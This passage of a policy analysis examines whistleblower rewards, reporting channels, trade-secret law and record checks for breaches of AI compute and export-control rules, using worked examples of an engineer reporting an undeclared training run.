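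The same rule gives BIS a reason to underpay informants. On a $20 million fine, a 30 per cent award costs the fund $6 million and a 10 per cent award costs $2 million, so the lower award leaves BIS $4 million more for its own work. If the Secretary used the discretion in the word "may" to refuse an award, BIS could spend the full $20 million. Congress could remove most of this conflict by making awards mandatory, as the House bill does, and adopting the restriction IAPS proposed.

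## Do rewards work, and how large would they have to be?

The sponsors of the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act expect money to bring insiders forward. For any one insider, that depends on whether the likely gain from reporting outweighs the likely loss. Someone who knows of a breach will report it if

p × s × F + M > C

The expected award is p × s × F, where p is the chance that the report leads to a fine and an award, s is the reporter's share, and F is the fine the government collects. M, the moral value of reporting, is the amount the person would give up to have done the right thing. C, the expected personal loss, is the possible loss multiplied by the chance of suffering it.

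### One engineer, two fines

Suppose an engineer at a large AI developer would lose $3 million in pay and unvested shares if a report wrecked their career, and the chance of this is one half. The expected cost is $1.5 million. The $3 million is an assumption, but the odds are in line with *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), which found that whistleblowing harmed careers in 43 to 57 per cent of its cases. Staff leaving OpenAI once also risked losing vested shares, but AIWI reports that the company has removed the non-disparagement clauses behind that threat from its contracts, and that Anthropic has dropped similar terms.

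The table compares two breaches the engineer might report. Both columns are hypothetical because Congress has not passed the export-control bill and California pays no awards.

| | Export-control breach | Breach of a state AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Fine collected | $200 million | $1 million |
| Reporter's share | 10% | 30% |
| Award if the report succeeds | $20 million | $300,000 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 20% |
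| Expected award | $2 million | $60,000 |
| Expected personal cost | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Moral value needed to tip the balance | None | More than $1.44 million |

The expected export-control award exceeds the engineer's expected loss by $500,000. The expected state-law award covers only 4 per cent of that loss, although the share is three times as large and the chance of success twice as high. Even if California paid out the whole $1 million fine and success were certain, the engineer would still expect to lose $500,000. At a 30 per cent share and a 20 per cent chance of success, the fine would have to exceed $25 million for money alone to make reporting worthwhile.

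Even the export-control case is less attractive than it looks, because the engineer needs a 7.5 per cent chance of success to break even and few tips lead to awards. In fiscal 2024 the SEC rewarded about one person for every 530 tips, or about one for every 230 excluding the tips from two people who sent more than half of them. At one in 230, the expected award falls below $90,000. An engineer with purchase orders and a manager's emails should do much better than the average tipster, but nobody has published figures that show how much better. The odds also depend on how active the authorities are. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, describes reduced enforcement by the SEC and the Justice Department and lower awards.

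Delay also makes the award worth less to the engineer, who may lose the job within weeks and wait years for the money. If the engineer discounts future money by 7 per cent a year, a five-year wait reduces the value of the $2 million to about $1.4 million, which no longer covers the cost.

Most people also dislike risking their livelihood, and here they would get nothing nine times out of ten. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to them. On that assumption, an engineer who starts with $4 million and is sure to lose $1.5 million of it would need about a 21 per cent chance of success, almost three times the break-even figure.

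The same award is a much stronger incentive for someone who has less to lose. A freight clerk with an expected loss of $100,000 would break even on a fine of $10 million, given a 10 per cent share and a 10 per cent chance of being paid. Percentage awards should therefore be better at attracting reports about diverted chips, which warehouse and shipping staff often see, than reports about training runs, which mainly highly paid engineers understand.

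### Givati's model of the best award

An award that persuades one engineer to report may not be the best one for the government to offer. The economist and legal scholar Yehonatan Givati asked how small an award could be and still deter companies from breaking the law.

Givati's first result in *Of Snitches and Riches* (2017) is that the award should rise with the violator's gain relative to the penalty. In a simplified version of the model, a company gains G from a breach and pays a fine F if somebody reports it successfully, so the breach is unprofitable only if the chance of a fine is greater than G ÷ F. A company that gains $50 million and risks a $200 million fine will obey if that chance is above 25 per cent. For a lesser breach that brings in $2 million and carries a $4 million fine, the chance has to be above 50 per cent. More witnesses must be willing to report the lesser breach,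 so the government may need to offer a higher award for it.

The award should also be larger when the reporter has more to lose. Givati suggests that a young employee at a start-up may need more than an older worker about to retire from a car manufacturer, because the younger one has more of a career at risk. The award should be larger still if true reports often fail, since people will not take the risk for a small chance of payment. When Givati wrote, the award rules of the SEC and the US tax authority took none of these factors into account.

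*A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016) finds a "nonmonotonic" relationship between how much a reporter stands to lose and the best award, meaning that the best award rises with the potential loss over some ranges and falls over others. One plausible reason is that when honest reporters stand to lose a great deal, an award large enough to persuade them would also attract too many false reports. Rewards are a better tool than extra investigators when the risk of false reports is small.

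The fine limits how large the award can be. Beri and Baker point out that if the award were larger than the fine, a company and an employee could agree to break the law, pay the fine, collect the award and split the profit. With a $1 million fine and a $1.5 million award, they would make $500,000 between them.

Together, these results make small fines a serious problem. If a developer gains $50 million by hiding a training run and risks a fine of $1 million, it will profit even if someone is certain to report it. An award large enough to compensate the engineer would also exceed the fine. Beri and Baker therefore recommend penalties larger than the expected gain from breaking the law, with awards set as a share of those penalties. They suggest that AI whistleblowers may need more than the SEC's 10 to 30 per cent unless the fines are very large. But they warn that a programme that starts out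 extremely generous could lead AI companies to fight other rules, such as audits, and that expanding one gradually may be wiser.

### Thirty famous whistleblowers

The remaining term in the inequality, M, is the hardest to measure. Ethan Beri of Oxford University and Mauricio Baker of RAND, a research institute, tried to estimate it from the histories of past whistleblowers. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group, and the other by Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work. Where they could not establish a fact for every case, they gave a range.

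| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they reported | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive, possibly alongside others | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Gained in their career | 17–30% |

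The typical person in the sample was a well-educated employee of about 45 at an organisation with more than 10,000 staff. Half made their first report internally, but at least 83 per cent had reported outside the organisation by their last. Many had hesitated to report. At least 43 per cent feared retaliation, at least 47 per cent felt social pressure, and at least 40 per cent doubted that anyone would act.

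The way the cases were selected probably explains much of why moral motives were so common, so the result does not show that awards are unnecessary. Only four of the 30 people used a legal process that could have paid them. If the expected award is zero, the inequality becomes M > C, and only people who care enough to bear the whole cost themselves will report. The sample could therefore include few others. It cannot show whether a colleague who saw the same wrongdoing but cared somewhat less, and kept quiet, would have reported it for an award.

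Beri and Baker acknowledge this weakness. Their lists include only people whose reports got through, and they tried to compensate by noting what they could find about colleagues who stayed silent. They also compared several accounts of each case to guard against people describing themselves too favorably. They cite some support from a 2010 study of 26 people who had reported pharmaceutical companies. Those people stood to receive a share of the money recovered, yet gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. Half of them had also suffered stress-related health problems, which are easy to leave out of C.

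The sample is least reliable on anonymity. People who stay anonymous rarely become famous, so a list of famous whistleblowers will miss most of them. The SEC's 2015 figure, that about 20 per cent of award recipients were anonymous, is probably a better guide, although it is a decade old. Beri and Baker think distress may have kept some people from considering anonymity. Of the four people in the sample who sought it, two later had their identities exposed.

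Retaliation may be overstated for a similar reason, because the press is more likely to report a dismissal than a problem that was quietly corrected. The sample is also so small that, even if it were random, 17 victims of retaliation out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 39 to 73 per cent. The figures are good enough to show that an engineer's fear of losing a career is reasonable, but not to decide how large an award should be.

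### Do people respond to money?

Financial rewards make people more willing to report wrongdoing, according to the summary of earlier studies in Niklas Wallmeier's *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* (2023), which Beri and Baker cite. Wallmeier's own laboratory experiment tested the effects of giving whistleblowers immunity and anonymity, not rewards.

Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021), in *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards*, survey several such experiments. In one, by Klaus Abbink and Kevin Wu, rewards strongly deterred illegal deals between people who met only once, but had limited effects when the same people dealt with each other repeatedly. In chip smuggling, a reward may therefore work better on a new freight company or a recently hired clerk than on a ring that has already moved several shipments together. Members of such a ring have built up trust, and each knows what the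 others could reveal.

Laboratory experiments usually involve stakes of a few dollars and put nobody's career at risk, so evidence from real programmes also matters. Studies of the SEC's programme suggest that it deters some fraud. Outside finance, the most striking estimate in Nyreröd and Spagnolo's survey comes from Jetson Leder-Luis, who studied private lawsuits over fraud against Medicare, the US health insurance scheme for older people. He compared spending on the types of care whistleblowers had challenged with spending on similar care they had not challenged. In four large cases, the lawsuits prevented more than $18 billion of spending in the first five years, on average 6.7 times what the defendants paid to settle.

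Leder-Luis chose large cases that had succeeded, so the average lawsuit probably prevents much less. Medicare also pays for millions of similar treatments, so a drop in false claims appears in its records. BIS has no record of chips that smugglers decided not to move, so it would find it hard to tell whether its programme was working.

How people respond to rewards also depends on why they report. In *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, Heyes and Kapur modelled competing psychological theories of whistleblowers' motives and found that the best policy depends on the motive. It generally doesn't impose the largest possible penalties or routinely pursue every complaint, even if pursuing complaints costs nothing.

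This is a reason not to simply raise F. An employee who wants to stop a dangerous project may hesitate if the fine would ruin the company and put hundreds of colleagues out of work, whereas someone with a grudge might welcome that outcome. Concern for the organisation had made only two of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers hesitate. But all 30 eventually reported, and loyalty may be much more common among people who never did. AI developers also pay many of their staff partly in shares, so a large fine would take money from those employees as well as the company.

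Almost none of this evidence comes from AI companies. Beri and Baker know of only one other paper devoted to AI whistleblower policy, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), and describe its approach as more theoretical than theirs. Nobody seems to have tested how staff at AI developers or cloud providers would respond to an award.

### Could an award weaken conscience?

Some critics worry that paying people to report wrongdoing makes a moral act feel like a transaction. If they are right, an award would raise the expected payment in the inequality but lower M. Beri and Baker write that the earlier studies Wallmeier summarises conflict on this point.

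In a laboratory experiment, Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo found that rewards increased reporting and did not substantially reduce other motives. Stefano Fiorin asked employees of the Afghan education ministry to report colleagues who missed work. Among employees who knew that the absent colleagues might be punished, 15 per cent reported without payment, but only 10 per cent did so when offered money. Fiorin's result shows that a reward can backfire outside the laboratory, but it may not apply to export controls, because people may feel differently about informing on a poorly paid teacher and on an executive who ships servers to China.

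If crowding out is a real danger, it is greatest for small awards. In the export-control example, the offer would reduce reporting only if it destroyed more than $2 million worth of moral motivation. In the state-law example, the award is worth only $60,000 to the engineer, so a modest loss of moral motivation would leave fewer people willing to report than if the state had offered nothing. Beri and Baker conclude that the benefits of rewards seem to outweigh the drawbacks. That conclusion is reasonable for large fines but less certain for small ones.

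### False tips and staged breaches

An award also tempts people to send in exaggerated or false reports. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed, because a company has little reason to obey the law if it is likely to be fined anyway.

Suppose the fine is $200 million, and a guilty company has a 30 per cent chance of paying it and an innocent one 5 per cent. Breaking the law then adds 25 percentage points to the risk, or $50 million to the expected fine. If careless investigators raise the innocent company's risk to 15 per cent, breaking the law adds only $30 million. A company that could gain $40 million by breaking the law would obey it in the first case but not in the second.

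BIS can reduce this danger by checking reports properly, which requires staff, and by punishing deliberate lies. Spagnolo, Buccirossi and Immordino, in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, note that false reports have not been a major problem in several US programmes. In their model, a severe risk of retaliation requires both larger rewards and tougher penalties for false reports. The Senate bill's perjury condition would likewise penalise deliberately false reports.

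A dishonest informant could arrange a breach in order to report it for the reward. Grunewald argues that this rarely makes financial sense, because conspirators who staged a violation with a $10 million penalty would get back at most $3 million. They could profit only if somebody else paid the penalty, for instance if an employee tricked their employer into an illegal sale and then reported it. Grunewald knows of no case in which this has happened under a successful programme.

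Using a shell company that commits the violation and then goes bankrupt without paying would not get around this, because awards under the SEC programme and the Senate bill are based on money collected, so the informant would get nothing either. US programmes also differ on whether accomplices can receive awards. According to Nyreröd and Spagnolo, the tax authority can refuse an award to someone who "planned and initiated" the wrongdoing, but not to every participant. It paid the banker Bradley Birkenfeld $104 million even though he went to prison for his part in a tax-evasion scheme. The SEC is stricter and pays nothing to people convicted of a related crime. The tax authority's approach may suit smuggling better, because the person who forged the shipping papers is often the one who can prove the scheme. However, paying a convicted smuggler would be politically awkward.

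### Would employees bypass their employer?

Companies often object that an employee who could earn millions from the government has no reason to warn a manager. Most of the SEC's successful whistleblowers did tell their company first, but the figures are old and cover only people who received awards.

Iwasaki (2025), a legal scholar at Harvard, uses a model to show that both sides of this argument can be right. In the model, as the external reward increases from zero, internal reporting rises to a peak and then falls to zero. The initial rise makes sense if managers take warnings more seriously when they know the employee could go to the authorities instead.

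Very large rewards reduce internal reporting because an employee whose warning persuades the employer not to break the law gets no award, as there is no fine. *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting*, Iwasaki's summary for a legal blog, explains that the employee also avoids the personal harm that would follow from the crime and an external report. Avoiding that harm is worth more than a modest reward, but if the reward were very large, most employees would keep quiet internally and wait to report the crime externally.

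The risk that rewards discourage internal reporting matters most before a compute rule has been broken. A salesperson who warns the compliance department about a suspicious order may stop the sale, leaving no breach to reward. The government can reduce the temptation to wait by paying less to people who delay, as the SEC does. Where managers are part of the scheme, the government should want employees to bypass them.

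### When fines are too small

A percentage award can work for large export-control fines that the government can collect. It will do little for a researcher who knows that a developer has lied about its safety framework if the most the state can collect is $1 million. The simplest solution is to raise the fine. If legislators refuse, they could instead offer whistleblowers a fixed sum, replace their lost wages or cover their legal costs.

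A fixed award does not depend on the size of the fine, but the ceiling still applies. To cover the engineer's $1.5 million cost at a 20 per cent chance of success, the state would have to offer $7.5 million. A company and an employee could then stage a violation that cost them $1 million and share the remaining $6.5 million. Keeping the award below $1 million would prevent this, but would add less than $200,000 to the engineer's expected gain. Fixed awards are therefore more useful for people with less at stake, such as contractors and junior staff.

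The money for awards would also have to come from somewhere other than the fines. Congress planned to fund awards under the Treasury's whistleblower programme for money laundering from yearly appropriations, but Nyreröd and Spagnolo note that the law creating the programme did not include the money. An insider would be unwise to rely on an award that depends on a future budget.

Replacement pay would compensate whistleblowers for the wages they lose. The state might pay a dismissed engineer's salary for up to three years if officials found the report credible, whether or not it led to a fine. This would make reporting much less risky, because the engineer would be paid when the loss occurs. It would also make collusion less attractive, since the money would only replace wages the engineer would have earned anyway. *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire* (De Mot, 2024) offers some theoretical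 support, finding that rewards based on a worker's productivity are better than rewards based on the employer's gain from breaking the law, once the model accounts for how rewards distort hiring. Pay is an imperfect but practical measure of productivity.

If 20 engineers a year made credible reports and half of them lost jobs that paid $500,000, replacing their pay for three years would cost $15 million. A state or a levy on large developers could cover that, but a fund that relied on small fines could not.

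Deciding who qualifies would be harder. Someone who expects to be laid off could file a weak report to secure three years' pay. An honest whistleblower might have to prove why the company dismissed them, and AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) warns that employers often defeat valid claims by arguing that they had mixed motives. If the state paid first and recovered the money from the employer later, the whistleblower would avoid most of that dispute, but the state would have to cover the cost if the employer won.

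A legal fund is the cheapest of these options. Specialist lawyers will work for a share of a large award but not a small one, and *Financial Rewards for Whistleblowers in the Fight Against Economic Crime* (2025) lists access to such lawyers among the main benefits of reward programmes. At a 20 per cent chance of success, a lawyer who took a third of the $300,000 state-law award could expect only $20,000, which might not pay for a week's work by a small team. If legal fees make up $300,000 of the engineer's expected cost, a fund that paid them would improve the balance by five times as much as the award, which has an expected value of $60,000.

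Such a fund could also help before anyone reports. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the AI whistleblower bills in Congress do nothing for a researcher who is still deciding whether to report and fears a ruinous lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement, even if the company would eventually lose. An hour with a lawyer might establish that the agreement is unenforceable, or that the evidence is too weak. Beri and Baker want the whistleblower office itself to include an advice body that could tell people whether they have reasonable grounds to report. Such advice would be valuable for compute rules, because even a technician with good evidence may not know whether a breach has occurred.

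### Why the EU protects but does not pay

The European Union reduces C through the protections in its Whistleblower Directive and leaves the award at zero. In *Myths and numbers on whistleblower rewards*, Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021) describe European authorities as much less enthusiastic about rewards than American ones. They argue that much of the published criticism of rewards, some of it from important institutions, has no empirical backing or contradicts independent research. Both economists have long argued for taking rewards seriously, but the US evidence mostly supports them on false tips and internal reporting.

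The EU's position has some logic, because dismissing an employee is generally harder in Europe than in the United States and engineers there usually earn less, so an award has a smaller expected cost to cover. Protection also covers people whose information never leads to a fine. But while a court can order a company to reinstate an engineer, it cannot make other companies hire them, and in a small industry being shut out by other employers may be a greater loss than the original job.

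Unlike California, the EU has fines large enough to support percentage awards. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a €300 million fine for hiding a training run. With a 10 per cent share and a 10 per cent chance of success, an informant's expected award would be €3 million, twice the engineer's expected cost if the two currencies are treated as equal.

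Rewards would not help if the authority targeted the people who came forward. Critics accused the German payments company Wirecard of suspect accounting in 2008, 2015 and 2016. As Nyreröd and Spagnolo recount, Germany's financial regulator pursued the accusers for market manipulation instead of investigating the company. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that it could not find $2 billion, and its shares fell from €104 to less than €2 in nine days. An informant who expected that response from the regulator would have estimated that p was close to zero and C was very high, so the offer of 30 per cent of any fine would have been worth almost nothing to them.

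Nyreröd and Spagnolo list Hungary, Lithuania and Slovakia among the EU countries that pay informants in certain fields. But a national programme would probably not help someone who reports an undeclared training run, because only the Commission enforces that part of the AI Act and the fine would not go to the national authority. The EU would have to change its law to give the informant a share of the fine.

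## How could a channel protect the reporter, guard company secrets and check the report?

Suppose an engineer in Oregon schedules jobs for a cloud provider. In the spring, one customer, an AI developer, ran a single job on 16,000 H100 chips for 90 days. In the autumn, the developer began selling a new model in Europe and described it as cheap to train. A training run of that size almost certainly exceeds the EU's threshold, so the engineer suspects that the developer should have notified the European Commission and did not.

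The engineer could write to the Commission's AI Office through its anonymous online tool. But the employer might work out who wrote the report and sue over the secrets in it. The Office would also have no easy way to tell whether the accusation was true.

### How an employer could trace a report

The contents of a report can identify its author. Suppose 40 people at the provider can see the job queue and 15 can see which customer rents the cluster, but only four can see both. A report that names the customer and gives the job's length probably came from one of those four. If the engineer leaves out the customer's name, the employer would have to consider all 40 people, but the AI Office wouldn't know which developer to investigate.

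Computer logs narrow the search further. Cloud providers commonly record who opens a customer's file, so an engineer who looked up the contract out of curiosity may already stand out. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises a report, based on an unnamed source, that OpenAI's security team looks for leakers by feeding news stories about the company's internal affairs into a version of ChatGPT with access to staff emails and Slack messages. The system searches for files and conversations that contain the published facts and lists who could have read them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The method requires a text to compare with company records, so an investigator should avoid quoting a confidential report when asking a company for records.

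Employers also install monitoring software on employees' phones and computers and use AI to look for unusual behaviour, according to TIME, which reports this of both companies and governments. Psst, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in technology companies and government, warns that even a personal phone can expose its owner if it has a workplace app on it. On the login page of its online safe, Psst also warns anyone using a work device that their employer may already have logged the visit.

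Reporting inside the company does not avoid these problems. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cites research in which people who had reported internally accounted for more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This does not show that internal reporting is more dangerous than external reporting, because most people report internally first. AIWI also found that only the EU appendix of OpenAI's policy mentions getting a reporter's consent before sharing identifying information.

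### Lawyers, encrypted inboxes and advisers

A lawyer is usually the safest first contact. Legal privilege generally keeps the conversation confidential, and the lawyer can act as a go-between, as with anonymous tips to the SEC. But lawyers can be expensive, and few know what a training run is. Psst offers a free first consultation and aims to arrange it within five days. The engineer would have to give only a means of contact, such as a new email address, and not a name.

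An encrypted inbox is cheaper and available at any hour. Psst's online safe encrypts a report on the sender's device, and only its legal team has the key. The company's name and the area of work stay readable so the lawyers can notice when two people deposit related concerns. A depositor can ask for advice at once or only if there is a match. If a finance clerk at the same provider had deposited a report about a strange invoice, the lawyers could contact the clerk and the engineer separately, without telling either who the other was.

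The Applied Social Media Lab at Harvard has built prototypes that would take this further. One splits each encrypted report into pieces and stores them on independent servers, which release the pieces only when enough people have reported the same kind of problem at the same company, so nobody has to be the first to come forward. But nobody reads a report that never gets a match, which makes the design a poor fit when only four people know the facts.

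Anonymous inboxes also attract people who only pretend to be insiders. ASML addresses this by letting senders prove where they work without giving a name. In one version, the engineer uses a work email account to send an innocent-looking grocery list containing a unique code. The company's mail system adds a cryptographic signature, which a server checks to confirm that the company address is genuine. This would reassure the AI Office, but it leaves an odd email in the employer's records.

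The engineer may want to know whether the suspicion makes sense before reporting anything. AIWI's *Third Opinion* service lets the engineer ask independent experts. The engineer submits a question through the Tor network, which hides the sender's location by relaying traffic through several computers, and receives a code for logging back in. AIWI helps refine the question, finds the experts and passes on their answers. The process can take several weeks. The question must contain nothing confidential and must not point to the employer. An acceptable example is "How can an outsider tell one large training run from many small ones?" AIWI also suggests rewriting the question with an AI model on the sender's own computer to disguise the engineer's writing style.

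The experts can explain what to look for, but they never see the evidence, so they cannot say whether this developer broke the law. AIWI also warns that it cannot guarantee complete security. Advice services can come under pressure themselves: one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign about internal whistleblower channels, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

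### Visits that everyone makes

Encryption protects a message on its way between two computers, but not from a camera filming the sender's screen or a hidden program on the laptop that reads the message before it is encrypted. Baker and colleagues, who were thinking of governments determined to hide a violation, point out that Tor and similar tools were not designed for people under that kind of surveillance.

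Their alternative is for staff to talk to an inspector in person, in a building that the inspector has secured, perhaps a small office near the company's own. The company would regularly send all the relevant employees, whether or not they had anything to say, and every visit would last the same time, such as half an hour. Otherwise, someone watching the door could identify people with concerns by who went or how long they stayed.

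The visits would take little staff time. If a provider sent 200 people for half an hour four times a year, they would spend 400 hours in total, about a fifth of one employee's working year, plus travel. Sending everyone would be impractical at the largest companies, since Amazon's cloud business and TSMC each have around 100,000 staff, so Baker and colleagues would limit the visits mainly to the most relevant people. A dishonest company could then leave out those who know too much. The inspector could look for missing staff by checking publications and social media and by comparing the number of visitors in each role with what is normal, and could test whether visitors know what their supposed jobs require. An impostor sent by the company could also use the visit to report the deception.

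The visits would protect the reporter while they talked to the inspector, but not afterwards. If the inspector demanded one customer's logs the day after the scheduling team's visit, the provider could guess where the tip came from. The inspector could wait until other teams had visited too, or ask for several customers' logs at once. With quarterly visits, an engineer who noticed the job just after one visit would also have to wait for the next to report it, and by then the job would be almost finished.

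No current law requires such visits, and the Oregon engineer probably does not need them. Baker and colleagues accept that Tor or another anonymous service may be good enough for employees whom nobody is watching closely. The visits make more sense for a secret government project, where the employer might try to stop a message from getting out.

### What trade-secret law allows

A customer's name, the size of a cluster and the price of a chip-hour may all be trade secrets. *Title 18* of the U.S. Code gives people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. Contractors have the same immunity as employees.

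Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements. An employer that does not can still sue the employee for taking trade secrets, but cannot recover legal fees or exemplary damages, which are extra damages for deliberate wrongdoing. Temple Law cites a 2017 case in which the owners of a trade secret could not recover either because they had not mentioned the immunity.

Congress chose an immunity because a lawsuit can ruin even someone who wins it. But in the first reported decision to apply the provision, *Unum Group v. Loftus*, the employee still had to face a lawsuit. Timothy Loftus, a director at the insurance company Unum, removed boxes of documents from the office in 2016, days after the company's lawyers interviewed him in an internal investigation. He gave the documents to his own lawyer, and Unum sued. The court refused to dismiss the case because it could not tell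 which documents Loftus had taken or what he planned to do with them. It ordered him and his lawyer to hand the documents over to the court, destroy all copies and give nothing to any third party without permission.

In *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that the court wrongly treated the immunity as an ordinary defence, which an employee can establish only through the litigation that Congress wanted to prevent. The order also seemed to stop Loftus from giving the documents to the government.

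The immunity succeeded in a later case, *Christian v. Lannett*. According to Mondaq, Unum had sued first, so the court in that earlier case had to work from the company's version of events, and it was unclear what breach of the law Loftus was investigating. The engineer's lawyer could reduce the risk that the immunity fails by writing down the suspected breach, and why each document matters, before the engineer takes anything.

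As worded, the immunity does not cover a report the engineer sends straight to the EU's AI Office, because the office is not a federal, state or local authority in the United States. It does cover showing the evidence to a lawyer. The EU's Whistleblower Directive treats trade secrets in a qualifying report as lawfully disclosed, but an employee on an American contract probably cannot rely on the directive.

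### Confidentiality agreements and government secrets

Even if the engineer is immune from trade-secret claims, the provider could still sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement. American courts are often unwilling to enforce such agreements against people who report crimes to the government, but they differ on how many documents an employee may take. A court might also see less reason to protect a report about a breach of European law.

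Reporters who take more than they need are in the weakest position. Arnold & Porter (2025) describes Callington, an employee of the safety-testing company UL, who told the *New York Times* that UL had failed to detect migrant child labour at its customers' suppliers. UL found that he had moved more than 76,000 confidential documents into his own possession and storage accounts and given some to the newspaper. It fired him and sued him over trade secrets. The immunity does not mention disclosures to journalists, even of serious wrongdoing.

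It also does not override other laws, and it explicitly does not authorise acts that are otherwise illegal, such as breaking into files. If the 16,000 chips had been running a classified project for the US military, the engineer could lawfully describe it only to people authorised to receive the information, such as a department's inspector general (its internal watchdog). Describing it to the AI Office could be a serious crime.

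A careless reporter can also break export controls, which cover some technical information as well as goods. Sending that information abroad, or showing it to a foreign national, can count as an export. Emailing a chip's design files to Brussels might therefore break the rules that BIS enforces. Reporting the number of chips in a cluster or the dates of a job would not normally do so.

### A report without weights or code

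The engineer can avoid most of these dangers by disclosing very little. A useful report would give the site, the dates, the type and number of chips, the job's number in the scheduling system, the name of the model, and where the provider keeps the invoice and the log. These details fit into a short paragraph and need no attachments. A competitor could do little with a job number, but anyone who obtained the model's weights could run the model.

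Baker and colleagues suggest that the company and the inspector agree in advance on what employees may share and what the inspector may ask. Employees could describe a suspected violation and say where to look, but could not transfer models, data or code. If an inspector pressed for commercial secrets, employees could tell the company. Employers might object less to a channel with these limits. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a clear reporting procedure can improve accountability while reducing the risk to trade secrets and security.

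A short report proves nothing, so somebody with legal powers has to obtain the records before the company alters or deletes them. If the engineer has reason to expect the company to do that, a lawyer could hold a copy of the one log that matters, which is much easier to justify than copying a large number of files.

Asking employees to check their company's declarations can expose secrets too. Suppose a future law required cloud providers to declare their largest jobs, and this provider declared that no customer had used more than 3,000 chips at once. The engineer would see the mistake immediately, but the provider would not want to show an inspector the full declaration, which would cover all its customers.

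Baker and colleagues propose a simple arrangement in which the company puts the declaration on an ordinary computer. The inspector may extract only a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits the file. The inspector uses the hash to check that this is the version the company relies on elsewhere. The engineer then reads the part about their own work. A representative of each side sits in the room, but neither can see the screen or keyboard. During a private visit, the engineer can tell the inspector that the declared number of chips is wrong. The inspector learns of a false statement without seeing the customer list, and the company does not know which lines the engineer read.

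The method suits text and spreadsheets but not model weights, which are usually too large for a personal computer. It also works only if the law requires declarations.

### Which records would settle the matter

The AI Office's easiest check would be to search its own files. If the developer notified the Commission about the model on time, the case is probably over, and neither company needs to hear about it. If not, the Office could use several other records to confirm or refute the engineer's report.

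| Record | What it should show if the engineer is right | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | About 35 million chip-hours sold to the developer | The developer may have paid through another company |
| Chip serial numbers | 16,000 H100s at the site | They show which chips are there, not who used them |
| Power readings | About 11 megawatts drawn by the chips for 90 days | Other customers' jobs also use power |
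| Job logs | A single job on all the chips | The provider could edit or delete them |

No single record is enough, but it is hard to falsify all of them consistently. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so if the provider claimed that the developer had used only 4,000 of them, those chips would account for less than 3 of the 11 megawatts. The provider would then have to name the customers who used the rest.

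Power use is a poor guide to the number of operations, so Baker and colleagues treat it mainly as a way to count chip-hours. They suggest electricity meters on each server's power supply, protected by seals and cameras, along with inspections for hidden cables and unmetered generators. Few if any data centres have such meters, so an investigator today would have to compare the provider's own readings with the electricity company's bills.

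The records might also clear the developer, for example by showing that the chips trained many smaller models. The engineer would then have described the facts accurately but drawn the wrong conclusion, which should not count as a false report. For the same reason, Baker and colleagues suggest paying rewards only after independent confirmation.

The AI Office can demand documents from the developer, but its powers over a cloud provider in Oregon are much weaker. It would probably first ask the developer for its copies of the invoices and its training records. It should ask about every large job run over a period of at least a year, because a request about only those 90 days would suggest that somebody had talked.

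### Staff, deadlines and feedback

Checking the engineer's report requires someone who has run a large cluster and can read its logs, an accountant who can trace payments between companies, and a lawyer. A small office cannot easily hire these people because the developers it investigates pay them far more.

A channel can receive more reports than its staff can check. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sift tens of thousands of tips a year. With 25,000 tips and 40 people, each person would handle more than 600 a year, or two or three each working day, which is too many to check invoices against power bills. Beri and Baker argue that failing to act on true reports also discourages future ones, because insiders expect less from reporting.

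A compute channel would probably receive far fewer reports. If 300 arrived each year and each took a day to sort, and 30 of them deserved 40 days of investigation each, the work would take 1,500 days a year, or about seven full-time staff. Most of that time would go to investigations. These numbers are guesses, but they suggest that a good office could be small.

Deadlines matter more for compute than for many other kinds of wrongdoing. In 80 per cent of Beri and Baker's 30 cases, the wrongdoing was ongoing rather than a single event, and where they knew the end date, it typically lasted about three years. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. A year's delay still leaves time to stop wrongdoing that lasts three years, but a training run may last three months, and a shipment of servers can leave the country within days.

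A single deadline, such as the 60 days that the Senate's bill would give BIS to assess a report, would therefore suit few cases. If servers are waiting at an airport, someone needs to read the report that day. The engineer's case can wait longer because the run is over. But cloud providers may routinely delete old logs, so the first step, within days, should be a request to preserve them.

Regular updates reassure reporters that somebody is working on the case. In its revised policy, OpenAI promises to acknowledge an internal report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. But AIWI found no commitment to the monthly updates that California requires during an investigation, and no way for a reporter to appeal. OpenAI may do more in practice than it promises in the policy.

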